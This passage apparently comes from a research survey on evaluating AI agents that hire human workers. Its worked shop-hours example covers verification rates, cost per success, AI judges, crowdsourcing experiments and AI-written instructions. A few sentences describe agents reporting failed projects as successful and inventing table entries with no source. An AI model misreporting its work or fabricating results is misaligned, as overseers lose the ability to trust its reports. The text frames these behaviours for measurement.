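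Their test set is a good pattern for planting human work. It contains standard correct solutions, unusual but valid ones, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the checker. For the shops, these would be a neat report, an honest report with a handwritten notice in the photo, a report that mistakenly gives holiday hours, and a fake with a photo from an online map. Without the unusual but honest reports, an agent that accepts only one type of report would look excellent.

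*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) used planted errors to test how well AI models detect fabricated citations. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both caught about 91% of the bad entries, but Opus wrongly flagged 15% of the good ones and DeepSeek wrongly flagged 70%. Letting a model search databases raised detection but often increased false alarms too, because the model tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it. An AI requester might similarly reject an honest report about a shop because the shop has no website.

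The researchers also found that the ranking of checkers changed with the definition of a fabricated citation, for example whether it included a real paper cited with the wrong details. Before the test starts, the tester needs to decide how to score borderline cases, such as a shop report with correct hours but a blurred photo.

The two rates do not tell the user how many errors to expect in the accepted work, which also depends on how much of the work was bad to begin with. Let b be the share of submissions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate. The share of accepted work that is bad is

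b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

Suppose 20% of the 200 shop reports are bad, detection is 80% and false rejection is 10%. The agent accepts 8 of the 40 bad reports and 144 of the 160 good ones, so 8 of 152 accepted reports, or 5.3%, are bad. Here is the same agent with more and less bad work:

| Submissions that are bad | Accepted work that is bad | Rejected work that is good |
|---|---|---|
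| 2% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 50% | 18% | 11% |

When bad work is rare, most rejections go to honest workers. Kim and colleagues found the same effect for citations. If 2% of citations are fabricated, even the best checkers they tested independently raise six to ten flags for each real fabrication. A tester can plant equal numbers of good and bad submissions to measure both rates efficiently, but should then recalculate the errors for a realistic mix. If half the submissions are bad, the agent may also reject work more readily than it would on a real job.

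### Why the stage scores do not multiply

Multiplying the stage scores together does not account for the fact that an agent can reject a report and pay someone to do it again. If 80% of reports are good and the agent detects 80% of bad ones, multiplying gives 64%, as if work could only be lost at each stage.

In the shop example, the agent rejects 48 of the 200 reports, of which 32 are bad and 16 good. If it has all 48 redone once, and the quality of the work and the checking stay the same, it gains about 35 more correct reports. The share that ends up both correct and accepted is

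q(1 − f)(1 + r) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.24 = 89%,

where q is the share of first attempts that are good and r is the share that the agent rejects.

| What the agent does | Correct | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Checks, without redoing anything | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Checks and has rejected work redone once | 89% | 5% | 6% |
| Checks and has work redone until it accepts it | 95% | 5% | 0% |

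Good verification can make up for weak specification. Suppose an agent's brief gets good work only 70% of the time, but the agent detects 95% of bad work and wrongly rejects 5% of good work. After rejected work is redone once, 88% of the agent's entries are correct. A second agent, whose brief gets good work 85% of the time but which never checks anything, gets 85% correct. Without money for redoing work, the first agent gets only 67% correct, and most of its remaining entries are missing.

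The agent in the table can't get more than 95% of the entries right, however many redos it uses, because it never redoes a bad report that it has accepted. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which is about AI agents rebuilding old software, notes the same limit on repeated attempts.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable if the first worker was lazy, but not if the brief caused the failure. If reports on the same 40 shops are bad every time, perhaps because those shops have holiday notices on the door, one redo leaves only 79% of the table correct. A tester should record the success rate of second attempts separately, and whether the agent changed its instructions before paying for them.

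### Integration

The integration score measures the quality of the final product when every accepted piece is known to be correct. The tester gives the agent the original goal and a set of correct but untidy submissions, with mixed time formats, twelve missing shops and two reports from a bakery that changed its hours between visits. The tester then compares the agent's table with a correct one. If a correct submission lists "9–1 and 2–6" and the agent's table lists "9–6", the agent lost the lunch break during integration. The table should clearly mark the hours of the twelve missing shops as unknown.

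The closest published measure comes from *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that create and direct teams of AI workers. An AI judge read the record of each run and scored the directing model out of 100 on decomposition, delegation and combining results. Combining results generally scored lowest. But the judge was told to score the model's actions and ignore whether the final answer was correct. An agent could follow a sensible-looking process and still leave out the lunch breaks, so the proposed score uses the product instead.

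Its main weakness is that real accepted work contains errors. At the rates used earlier, about eight of the 152 accepted reports would be wrong, and a careful agent might notice an error such as a bank listed as opening at 3 a.m. The tester can repeat the test with eight planted errors and count how many the agent catches or at least marks as doubtful. The score is also harder to apply to work such as a long written report, which has no table of correct answers.

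### Success per dollar and per hour

Stage scores show how an agent works, but a user also wants to know whether hiring through it is worth the money. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct result as

v = C / R,

where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the chance that it succeeds. If an agent never succeeds, the cost is infinite. Success per dollar is the same measure turned upside down, R/C. For hired work, C should include workers' pay, marketplace fees, the cost of running the model, and any rejected or repeated work that the requester pays for.

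The definition of success can change which agent scores better. Suppose success means one correct row of the table, each check costs $1, and the agent pays $5 for each report it accepts and nothing for those it rejects. Checking everything and redoing rejected work once costs about $1,190 for 179 correct rows, or $6.67 each. Accepting everything costs $1,000 for 160 correct rows, or $6.25 each, if workers behave the same without checks. The agent that leaves 40 wrong rows therefore scores better than the one that leaves ten. A better definition of success would be a whole table with, say, at least 170 correct rows and no more than 15 wrong ones.

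When measuring success per hour, the tester should report both elapsed time and total working time, because the two can differ widely. If each visit takes 20 minutes, 200 visits take 67 hours of work, but twenty people could finish them in an afternoon. Working time should include the time a human requester spends managing the job.

One comparison is with the AI working alone. In the shop example, it could copy many of the hours from websites, and if this produces an acceptable table, hiring people added nothing. It could not take photos, however much it spent. The lone AI should have the same budget as the AI that hires people. For *SwarmBench*, Gao and colleagues let a single model keep revising its work until it had spent as much as a team. On long-form writing, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26 alone, 31 alone with the larger budget and 41 when directing a team, so the extra spending explained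 about a third of the team's advantage.

The other comparison is the human-requester baseline, the result a person gets with the same goal, budget and pool of workers. Without it, a tester cannot tell a bad agent from a difficult project. Erol and colleagues also use a human baseline, but they assume that a qualified expert is nearly always right and estimate only the cost of the expert's time. That assumption does not hold for hiring, because workers also misunderstand tasks and fake work when the requester is human, as the 50% success rate in the puzzle experiment suggests.

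To measure the baseline, the tester gives people the same written goal and deadline as the agent, with similar marketplace accounts, and randomly assigns each worker to a human or AI requester so that nobody does the same job twice. Each requester should run several projects with different workers, as the managers did in the experiment by Weidmann and colleagues, because one unusually careful or careless worker can determine the result of a small project. The tester also needs to describe the human requesters, because an agent might outperform people who have never hired anyone online and still do worse than an experienced project manager.

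Suppose an agent spends $1,050 on each project, including $50 for the model, and succeeds in six out of ten. Each success costs $1,750. A person spends $1,000 and ten hours worth $30 each, and succeeds in eight out of ten, so each success costs $1,625. The agent costs less per project but slightly more per success.

### Who judges the result

To check shop hours, the tester can visit a random sample of the shops. Work without a clear right answer needs expert judges who do not know whether a person or an AI managed the project. *EuroExec* (2026) used blind grading like this for business questions. Experts answered 33 of the questions, and other experts graded their answers together with the AI answers without knowing which were which.

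AI judges cost less than human judges, and in *SwarmBench* their scores correlated fairly well with human scores (0.68 to 0.80). That is useful for ranking agents, but a judge can rank agents correctly and still score them all too high. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), one AI judge accepted 34% of the wrong answers in a maths test and rejected 16% of the right ones. AI judges usually err towards accepting answers, unlike the checking programs in *VerifierBench*. Nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes, so a panel of AI judges helps less than one might expect.

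The tester's answer key may also be wrong. Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their 267 original tasks because the existing graders were faulty. The software-rebuilding project found 28 faults in its own checks, 24 of which rejected correct work. Its researchers had at first blamed the AI model for all but one of the 28. If a competent human requester and an AI both fail the same item, the tester should check the answer key first.

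Large projects need partial credit, because a table with 179 correct rows is neither a complete success nor a failure. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated project 10 to 25 deliverables, each worth 3 to 18 points depending on its importance. A separate score for following rules drops to zero if the agent breaks a strict rule. An agent can still accumulate points for a product that nobody can use, such as 200 photos without any hours, so a tester should also report how many projects met the full standard.

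Partial credit can also reward guessing. If the agent invents hours for twelve missing shops and gets four right, it gains four points. Subtracting a point for each wrong row would turn that gain into a net loss of four points.

Some agents will report success when the project has failed. *DelegateEval* (2026) describes how newer benchmarks judge an agent's completed work rather than its answer. In one *SwarmBench* game, a treasure chest counts only once it has reached the base, whatever the agent says. Another *SwarmBench* task requires the agent to list the files it has saved, and the grader compares the list with the actual files.

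One proposed measure for hired work is the share of failed projects that the agent reports as successful. It works best alongside the agent's records. If the agent accepted a convincing fake, its report was an honest mistake. If the table gives hours for a shop but the records contain no submission or other source for them, the agent made them up.

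## What experiments with human requesters found

For about fifteen years, researchers have studied people who hire strangers online. Their experiments are the closest thing to a ready-made baseline for human requesters, and they supply most of the methods an AI requester might use to divide jobs and catch bad work. But many of the numbers are old, and workers can now use chatbots to do some of the work.

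### Three ways to divide a job

Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, a Microsoft Word add-in that sends paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. They found that roughly 30% of what workers returned on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did too little, such as one who corrected a single character in a paragraph full of mistakes. Others did too much. One replaced an adjective with ten synonyms, which left the sentence ungrammatical.

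Their remedy, called Find-Fix-Verify, turns editing into three smaller jobs:

1. **Find.** Six to ten workers each mark passages that need attention. The software keeps any passage that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers each rewrite one marked passage. They can see the whole paragraph but can only edit that passage.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Nobody who wrote a rewrite can vote.

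A worker who is free to choose will correct the easiest mistake and stop, so the software chooses the passage instead.

Workers shortened five test documents to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 a paragraph. Bernstein and colleagues then judged the grammar of all 126 suggested cuts themselves and found 37 ungrammatical. The voters rejected 19 of those 37 (a detection rate of 51%) and 15 of the 89 grammatical ones (a false rejection rate of 17%). Voting therefore reduced the share of bad cuts only from 29% to 20%. A checker with those rates could not deter faking in the shop example at $5 a shop, even if it checked every report, unless the pay rose to about $8.70.

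Voting worked better in proofreading, where workers picked the best rewrite instead of flagging the bad ones. Workers found 33 of the 49 errors, and the winning rewrites fixed 29 of those 33, even though 28 of the 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical. Picking the best rewrite requires only one good attempt, so an agent that has paid for several attempts may do better by comparing them than by judging each one alone.

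Dividing the work also caused new errors. In one sentence, two workers shortened different parts without seeing each other's cuts, and the parts no longer fitted together. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group that edited whole paragraphs, so their experiment does not show how much the division helped.

The study of CrowdForge, a 2011 system, did include such a comparison. CrowdForge divides work into "partition", "map" and "reduce" steps, terms borrowed from a method for spreading computation over many machines. To produce an article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline, several workers each submitted a single fact for each heading, and others turned the facts for a heading into a paragraph. The software then joined the paragraphs. Five articles made this way took an average of 36 small tasks and cost $3.26 each. The researchers also paid eight people about the same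 amount each to write a whole article alone.

Readers rated the group articles 4.01 out of 5 and the individual ones 3.75. The group articles also varied less in quality and were longer, at 658 words against 393. With only thirteen articles, the difference in ratings is barely significant, and readers rated how good the articles seemed, not whether the facts were true. The benefit of dividing the work is clearer in a second job, in which CrowdForge produced a table comparing family cars through 54 tasks costing $3.70 in total. The researchers could not get any worker to make such a table alone, even for more money.

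The workers who wrote the outlines decomposed the task, and one wrote a bad outline that damaged every later step of that article. As a safeguard, the researchers tried having a worker merge three outlines into one. In side-by-side comparisons, other workers preferred the merged outline 61% of the time.

Turkomatic, which Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann described in 2012, left even more of the planning to workers. A worker who received a job could either do it or split it into smaller tasks, which went to other workers with the same choice. Other workers then combined the answers. This only partly worked without supervision, and the results improved substantially when the requester corrected the plan. A worker several splits down sees only a fragment of the original request, and so may be unable to tell that an earlier worker misread it.

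Human requesters also needed several attempts to divide a job well. The CrowdForge team worked with two journalists to turn a scientific paper into a news story. They first gave workers the full paper and asked for its most important point, which was too much for one small task. Workers did better when they received only the abstract and an example of another abstract with the news opening written from it. Even then, none of the openings mentioned an important finding of the paper, that it was hard to predict which songs would become popular.

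### Instructions and feedback

Soylent also let users write their own requests to workers, which gave a rare measurement of how well ordinary people specify tasks. Five students and five administrative staff each saw a text before and after an edit, and wrote instructions for making that edit. One of the researchers wrote five more requests, and five workers attempted each of the fifteen. On average, 88% of workers understood what the requester wanted and made a good-faith effort, but only about 71% of the results were flawless. Requests with two requirements often failed. When a user wanted an image and proof that its licence allowed reuse, some workers found only an image. Users who mentioned the licence in the request's title got better results.

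Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, took one task from each of 135 Mechanical Turk requesters and had 167 workers rate the instructions. The average score for clarity was 4.1 out of 5, which is better than complaints about crowd work would suggest. But 77% of the requesters did not explain how they would decide whether to accept the work, so a worker could understand what to do and still not know what would lead to a rejection. In a separate experiment, they altered the instructions for one task and found that breaking the usual advice could affect results, although workers coped with flaws better than many people believed.

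Requesters can find some of the flaws by running a small trial. In the field experiment reported in *Prototype Tasks* (2017), workers tried a few samples of a task and commented on them, and the requester revised the task before posting it in full. The revised tasks produced better work than the originals. In *WingIt*, Manam and Quinn saved requesters time by using workers' guesses about what an unclear instruction meant. This approach can fail when the natural guess is wrong, as with the holiday notices described earlier.

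Feedback during the job can also help. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to write reviews of six products they owned. One group got no feedback, another rated its own reviews against a checklist, and a third got comments from an expert while it worked. An expert rated all the reviews from 1 to 9 without knowing which group each came from.

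| Feedback | People who started | People analysed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 49 | 5.69 |
| Own checklist | 67 | 20 | 6.35 |
| Expert's comments | 73 | 36 | 6.01 |

The checklist raised ratings by about half a standard deviation, which was not significantly different from the effect of the expert's comments. However, far fewer people remained in the checklist group. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that weak writers may have quit when they realised that they would be assessed, which would raise the average even if nobody improved. People with the checklist also improved by about a quarter of a point with each review they wrote, while people without feedback did not improve. Dropout is a less likely explanation for this result.

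Dow and colleagues also paid crowd workers two cents a review to rate the same work. The researchers removed ratings completed in under 20 seconds, and the remaining 2,229 showed no significant difference between the three groups. A requester who relied on these ratings would have concluded that feedback had no effect.

### Known answers and majority votes

Most requesters cannot pay an expert to read every submission, so they rely on statistical checks. One of the oldest is to mix in questions whose answers the requester already knows. These questions test the worker in much the same way as the planted submissions described earlier test the requester.

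Suppose each worker takes 20 shops, and the agent has already confirmed the hours of five of them by phone. Workers pass if they get at least four of those five right. An honest worker who is right 90% of the time passes 92% of the time. Someone who fakes everything and guesses correctly 30% of the time passes 3% of the time. But someone who fakes half the shops at random passes 34% of the time, so the check catches complete fraud much better than partial fraud. The check also stops working if workers learn which shops are the tests.

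Another check is to ask several people the same question and take the majority answer. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* tested the general idea on 1,000 questions with nearly 2,000 people. Averaged across all the questions, the crowd's combined answer was better than the average individual's.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether each of the 200 shops normally opens on Sundays. Each worker is right about 80% of the shops. If three workers visit each shop and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

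0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Now suppose the mistakes are not independent. It is Christmas week, and 30 of the shops have a notice on the door that misleads everyone who reads it. Workers make fewer mistakes at the other 170, so each worker is still right 80% of the time overall.

| Workers per shop | Pay at $5 a visit | Correct if mistakes are independent | Correct if 30 shops mislead everyone |
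|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | $3,000 | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | $5,000 | 94% | 85% |
| 9 | $9,000 | 98% | 85% |

With the misleading notices, the agent can never get more than 85% of the 200 shops right, however many workers it hires. Three workers will all give the same wrong answer for 30 shops, compared with only one or two if their mistakes were independent. An agent that treats a unanimous answer as settled will accept all 30. It would do better to spend the money on rewriting the brief than on more workers.

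A majority vote also treats every worker as equally reliable. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rate without knowing any of the right answers. Their example was doctors who disagreed about the same patients. The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each worker gives each wrong answer, uses those rates to calculate how likely each possible answer is to be right, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

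For example, the method might estimate that Ana is right 95% of the time and that Ben and Carl are right 60% of the time. Ana reports that a shop opens on Sundays, and the other two say it doesn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the shop opens are

(0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60)² ≈ 8.4 to 1,

or about 89%, although the majority says otherwise.

The basic method needs several workers to answer the same questions, and it assumes that their mistakes are independent given the right answer. The Christmas notices violate that assumption. If most workers copy the notice and Ana asks the shopkeeper, the method lowers its estimate of Ana's reliability because she keeps disagreeing with the others. Known answers can correct this because they come from outside the group. If the agent phones 20 shops chosen at random, there is about a 97% chance that at least one has a misleading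 notice.

### Workers who use chatbots

These checks become less reliable when workers secretly pass their tasks to a chatbot, because many workers may then submit answers from the same few models. According to an often-cited 2023 estimate, 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a summarising task. Newer figures differ widely between marketplaces.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when they copied and pasted text. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open-ended questions, or admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had about 50 people, so the Prolific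 figure is only four people. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot, or tell whether it had written an answer or corrected the person's grammar.

The survey included a reading question with a known answer. Three leading chatbots answered it correctly when the researchers tried them, but only 67% of the flagged people did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. Questions with known answers can therefore still catch careless people who use chatbots, but not someone who gives the chatbot every question. Checking for suspiciously fast work would not have identified the flagged people, who typically took longer than the others.

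The flagged answers were also more alike than the others. When asked who they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged people named a scientist or technologist, six of whom named Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 people. Some of these differences may come from the marketplace rather than the chatbots, since 41 of the 46 were on Mechanical Turk. In the baseline survey, 41% of people on Mechanical Turk also had closely related internet addresses.

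Similar answers are a problem for majority votes. If 84% of workers use chatbots and the agent picks three workers at random, the chance that at least two of them use chatbots is 93%. If only 8% of workers use them, the chance is about 2%. When the chatbots make the same mistake, the two chatbot users outvote the person who did the work, and the Dawid-Skene method will rate the chatbot users as the reliable ones.

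Preventing chatbot use is difficult. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the share flagged for AI use fell from 8% to zero, but the groups were too small to show that the request caused the drop. When they blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of people still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

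The researchers found no sign that any participant had used an agent that fills in web pages on its own, so in February 2026 they tested three of these agents on the survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. Anthropic's Claude completed the survey in 35 of 90 attempts, and Perplexity's agent in 28 of 90. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent's answers disclosed that an AI had filled it in. A simple question about AI use would therefore have caught nearly all of them, though workers could tell their agents to deny it.

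A worker hired to check a shop's hours in person could instead have a chatbot copy them from the shop's website. The agent can catch this by including some shops where it already knows that the hours on the door differ from those online. The problem is worse for written work, because an agent that hires a person for an independent human opinion may end up paying for another model's answer. A tester measuring an agent's use of human help therefore also needs to record how many of the agent's workers used AI.

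### What carries over to an AI requester

An AI requester can reuse most of these methods, because they deal with workers' mistakes regardless of who is hiring. It can ask some people to write and others to check, include examples, run a small trial and estimate error rates. Dai, Mausam and Weld asked in an early paper whether an autonomous agent could run a chain of crowd tasks better than a fixed program. An agent that hires people for a new goal must also decide what the tasks are and write them.

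Some methods that took people a long time may be quick for an AI. The expert in the product-review experiment spent about 60 hours assessing reviews, which made the workers' own checklist look much more efficient. A model could comment on every review within seconds, but it is less certain that workers would respond to its comments as they did to the expert's. Workers who got the expert's comments revised their reviews more than those who used the checklist, and Dow and colleagues suggest that the expert's authority or a fear of losing pay may partly explain this.

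The old success rates are a poor baseline for today's agents. Soylent's rates come from fifteen requests to workers in 2010, long before chatbots were common. A new baseline should also let human requesters revise their plans, because the CrowdForge team got its news story only after several failed attempts.

An AI may also have learned the wrong way to write for strangers. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to describe a long project once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The professionals gave the colleague broad goals and room to explore, and gave the AI rigid, detailed instructions. Neither style suits a $5 job for a stranger. Broad goals rely on expertise and shared background that a stranger lacks, and Petridis and colleagues cite earlier crowdsourcing research that found very dense instructions overwhelm workers.

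Unlike a human requester, an AI requester may be checking work that a worker secretly produced with the requester's own model. It may then miss the model's mistakes, since AI judges tend to make similar errors. A tester can measure this by planting the same factual errors in submissions written by people and by the requester's model, then comparing the detection rates.

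## How well people carry out instructions written by AI

Checking can keep bad work out of the final table, but workers need a good brief to produce good work. The specification score described earlier measures an agent's briefs by randomly giving competent workers either the agent's instructions or an expert's. Published experiments cover only parts of this design. In some, people follow AI-written instructions without an expert version for comparison. In others, the person decides what to ask the AI, or an AI judge reads the instructions and nobody follows them.

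Instructions can fail because a step is missing, the reader misunderstands a step, or the reader cannot tell that a step has gone wrong. Each cause needs a different remedy, so someone trying to improve an agent needs to know why its instructions failed as well as how often.

### One message and no questions

In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) built a browser game in which a person helps a stuck robot. The helper drives the robot to a goal, connects two of its parts, fetches an object, or finds the robot and then repairs it. The helper gets one written message and cannot ask questions, much like a worker who picks up a $5 task. Only some helpers see labels for the controls, parts or rooms.

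People wrote the first set of messages. In a later study, three AI models each wrote one message per scene for eight scenes, and 70 people made 560 attempts to act on them.

| Who wrote the message | Success with labels | Success without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71% | 64% |
| People, all attempts | 76% | 48% |
| People, each message counted once | 77% | 60% |

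It is unclear from these figures whether the models or the people wrote better messages. Helpers without labels succeeded in 57.5% of attempts with the models' messages, against 48% with human-written ones. But most human-written messages went to only one or two helpers, while some went to several. If each of the 321 messages that both kinds of helper tried counts equally, the human figure rises to 60%. The two studies also ran separately, and each model wrote only eight messages. In the models' study, helpers left every workload rating at its starting point in 206 of 556 questionnaires, so some may have been rushing.

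The human writers were ordinary participants, so the game does not show how the models compare with professional instruction writers. Even with labels, about a quarter of attempts failed, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

### Missing steps

Missing information is the easiest failure to look for in instructions. *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (2026) describes a system that produces illustrated assembly manuals. An AI judge checked a manual for 127 pieces of information and found 77 (61%). Removing the text cut this to 44, and removing the drawn path of the moving part cut it to 38.

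This kind of check takes few resources and shows exactly which items are missing from the manual, but nobody tried to assemble anything from it. A person might work out a missing item from the picture, or misread an item that the judge counted as present. Earlier research on AI-written assembly instructions often had the same weakness. According to *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026), one team scored its text with standard measures of similarity to a reference text, and another checked the order and position of parts in 50 simulated variants.

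### Job posts drafted by GPT-3.5

A brief can also look complete while lacking the details that matter. In June and July 2023, an online marketplace for remote work offered a random selection of its new employers help with writing their job posts. The employer typed a sentence or two, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo turned it into a full draft that the employer could edit. The experiment covered 181,962 employers, who posted about 50,000 jobs.

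When employers were offered an AI-written draft of their job post, about 75% accepted it, and most of those left the draft unedited, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, found that the offer cut writing time by 44% and made employers 19% more likely to post a job. But the resulting posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire.

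*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier draft of the study, includes an example that suggests what went wrong. An employer wanted an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in a list of business media. The AI-written job post repeated the request and added that the candidate should have research skills, attention to detail and time management skills. The post was longer, but it gave applicants no new details about the work, such as which publications to search or how far back to go.

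Wiles and Horton propose that the hiring rate fell because the tool encouraged people with little intention of hiring to post jobs, and because its generic wording led to poorer matches between applicants and jobs. The extra posts alone could account for nearly the whole fall. If 100 posts become 119 and none of the extra 19 leads to a hire, hires per post fall by 16%. The total number of hires did not change, which fits the first explanation. The AI-assisted posts were more alike than the others, but it is hard to tell how much their wording reduced hiring.

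Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers lost six times as much per post as employers gained in saved time. Before the tool, a long, detailed post usually meant that an employer had spent time on it and was serious about hiring. GPT-3.5 made all posts look about equally detailed, so people wasted time applying for jobs that nobody intended to fill.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the result does not measure current models. The experiment also stopped at hiring, so it did not measure whether the hired workers did the job well. But current models could still write polished instructions with little content. For the 200 shops, a post in the same style would ask for a reliable person with attention to detail and leave out that the user wants regular weekly hours. GPT-3.5 had only a sentence or two from the employer, whereas an agent running the whole project has the details. A tester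 can list the facts a worker needs and count how many the agent passes on.

### Words the reader does not know

In the repair part of the robot game, the components had invented names such as "Vornak". Helpers with labels could see which part was which. The others depended on the message:

| How the message identified the parts | Success with labels | Success without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 89% | 7% |
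| Names and visible descriptions | 94% | 58% |
| Visible descriptions only | 86% | 69% |

The writers knew that some helpers might not have the labels, but 19 of the 105 messages still used names alone. Ekpo and colleagues did not assign the wording at random, so people who described the parts may also have written better messages in other ways, but a name like "Vornak" is still of little use to a helper who has never seen one.

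Other missing information mattered less. When helpers had to fetch an object, they learned each room's name on entering it, and the difference between those with and without labels was not statistically significant. Ekpo and colleagues suggest that a message should focus on what the reader cannot easily find out during the task. For example, a worker standing outside a bakery can read the sign, but has to be told whether the user wants the holiday hours.

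Giving the same message to both kinds of reader also helps to distinguish missing steps from misunderstood ones. Of the 321 human-written messages, about 52% worked for both helpers and 15% failed for both, perhaps because the message left something out or the task was hard. Another 25% failed only for the helper without labels, probably because they relied on knowledge that this person lacked. The remaining 8% failed only for the better-informed helper, which suggests that chance and carelessness also matter. A tester should therefore give each brief to several people of each kind.

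### Errors the reader cannot see

A worker who notices a mistake can try again or ask for help, but a beginner may carry on without noticing it. The best evidence comes from a trial of hands-on laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks without human guidance.

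Test scores had suggested that AI would help a lot. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it.

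Other measures favoured AI slightly. On the core task completed most often, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, people with AI were also more likely to reach the step. Hong and colleagues added a pooled analysis of the tasks after seeing the results. It estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

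Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for such cases in the trial's chat transcripts and participants' notebooks. They concentrated on one task, in which people had to choose materials and a method before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Many of them had requested wrong ones as well, and the notebooks showed what they went on to use:

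| People with AI access | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

If 56 people had a workable plan, only 21% of them succeeded at the hands-on part, and clumsy technique looks like the main obstacle. If only 29 did, 41% of them succeeded, and the other 31 people were following plans that could not have worked at any skill level. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models often gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial's low success rate is therefore a poor guide to what people could do with current models.

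### When the AI leads

The laboratory trial is only indirect evidence of how well people would carry out an agent's orders, because the participants were in charge. They decided what to ask and when, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine. An agent directing a hired worker could demand a photo after every step and refuse to continue until it looked right, so the trial could understate how well the worker would do. It could also overstate this, because participants had unlimited attempts and could look things up elsewhere. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A worker on a small job may have neither the time nor the patience for repeated attempts and outside research.

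Some smaller experiments test this more directly, because the AI guides a person through a physical task. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), people got 39% of steps wrong without help and 16% wrong with AI guidance. A different form of guidance did almost as well, at 18%, so much of the benefit may come from having any decent instructions. People who used the AI on their first trial later got 18% of steps wrong when working alone, though practice may explain part of that improvement.

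Live guidance can also tell people whether a step has gone right. *Vid2Coach* (2025) tested a system that turns how-to videos into spoken help. In this small study, five people finished a recipe with the system, compared with one in the comparison condition, and average mistakes fell from 11 to about 4. Participants said they felt they had done well because the system kept confirming their progress. A beginner working from a written brief doesn't get that confirmation.

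Confirming that a step is done also takes effort. *Generative Tutorial* (2026) gave 24 people live visual instructions and had them make a gesture to confirm each completed step, which one participant found difficult while holding flowers. The procedures were fixed in advance, so the study did not test whether an AI could plan the steps itself or adapt when someone departed from them, both of which an agent managing a real worker would need to do.

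Results also depend on how the tester scores a sequence of steps. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants followed AI-rewritten product manuals and got fewer than half the steps right without human help. But after any error, the researchers counted every later step as wrong. Someone whose only error was at step five of ten would score 40%. Some errors came from pop-up advertisements that made people lose their place, even though the instructions were clear. A tester should therefore record the first error and its cause as well as the final score.

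### Comparing an agent with an expert

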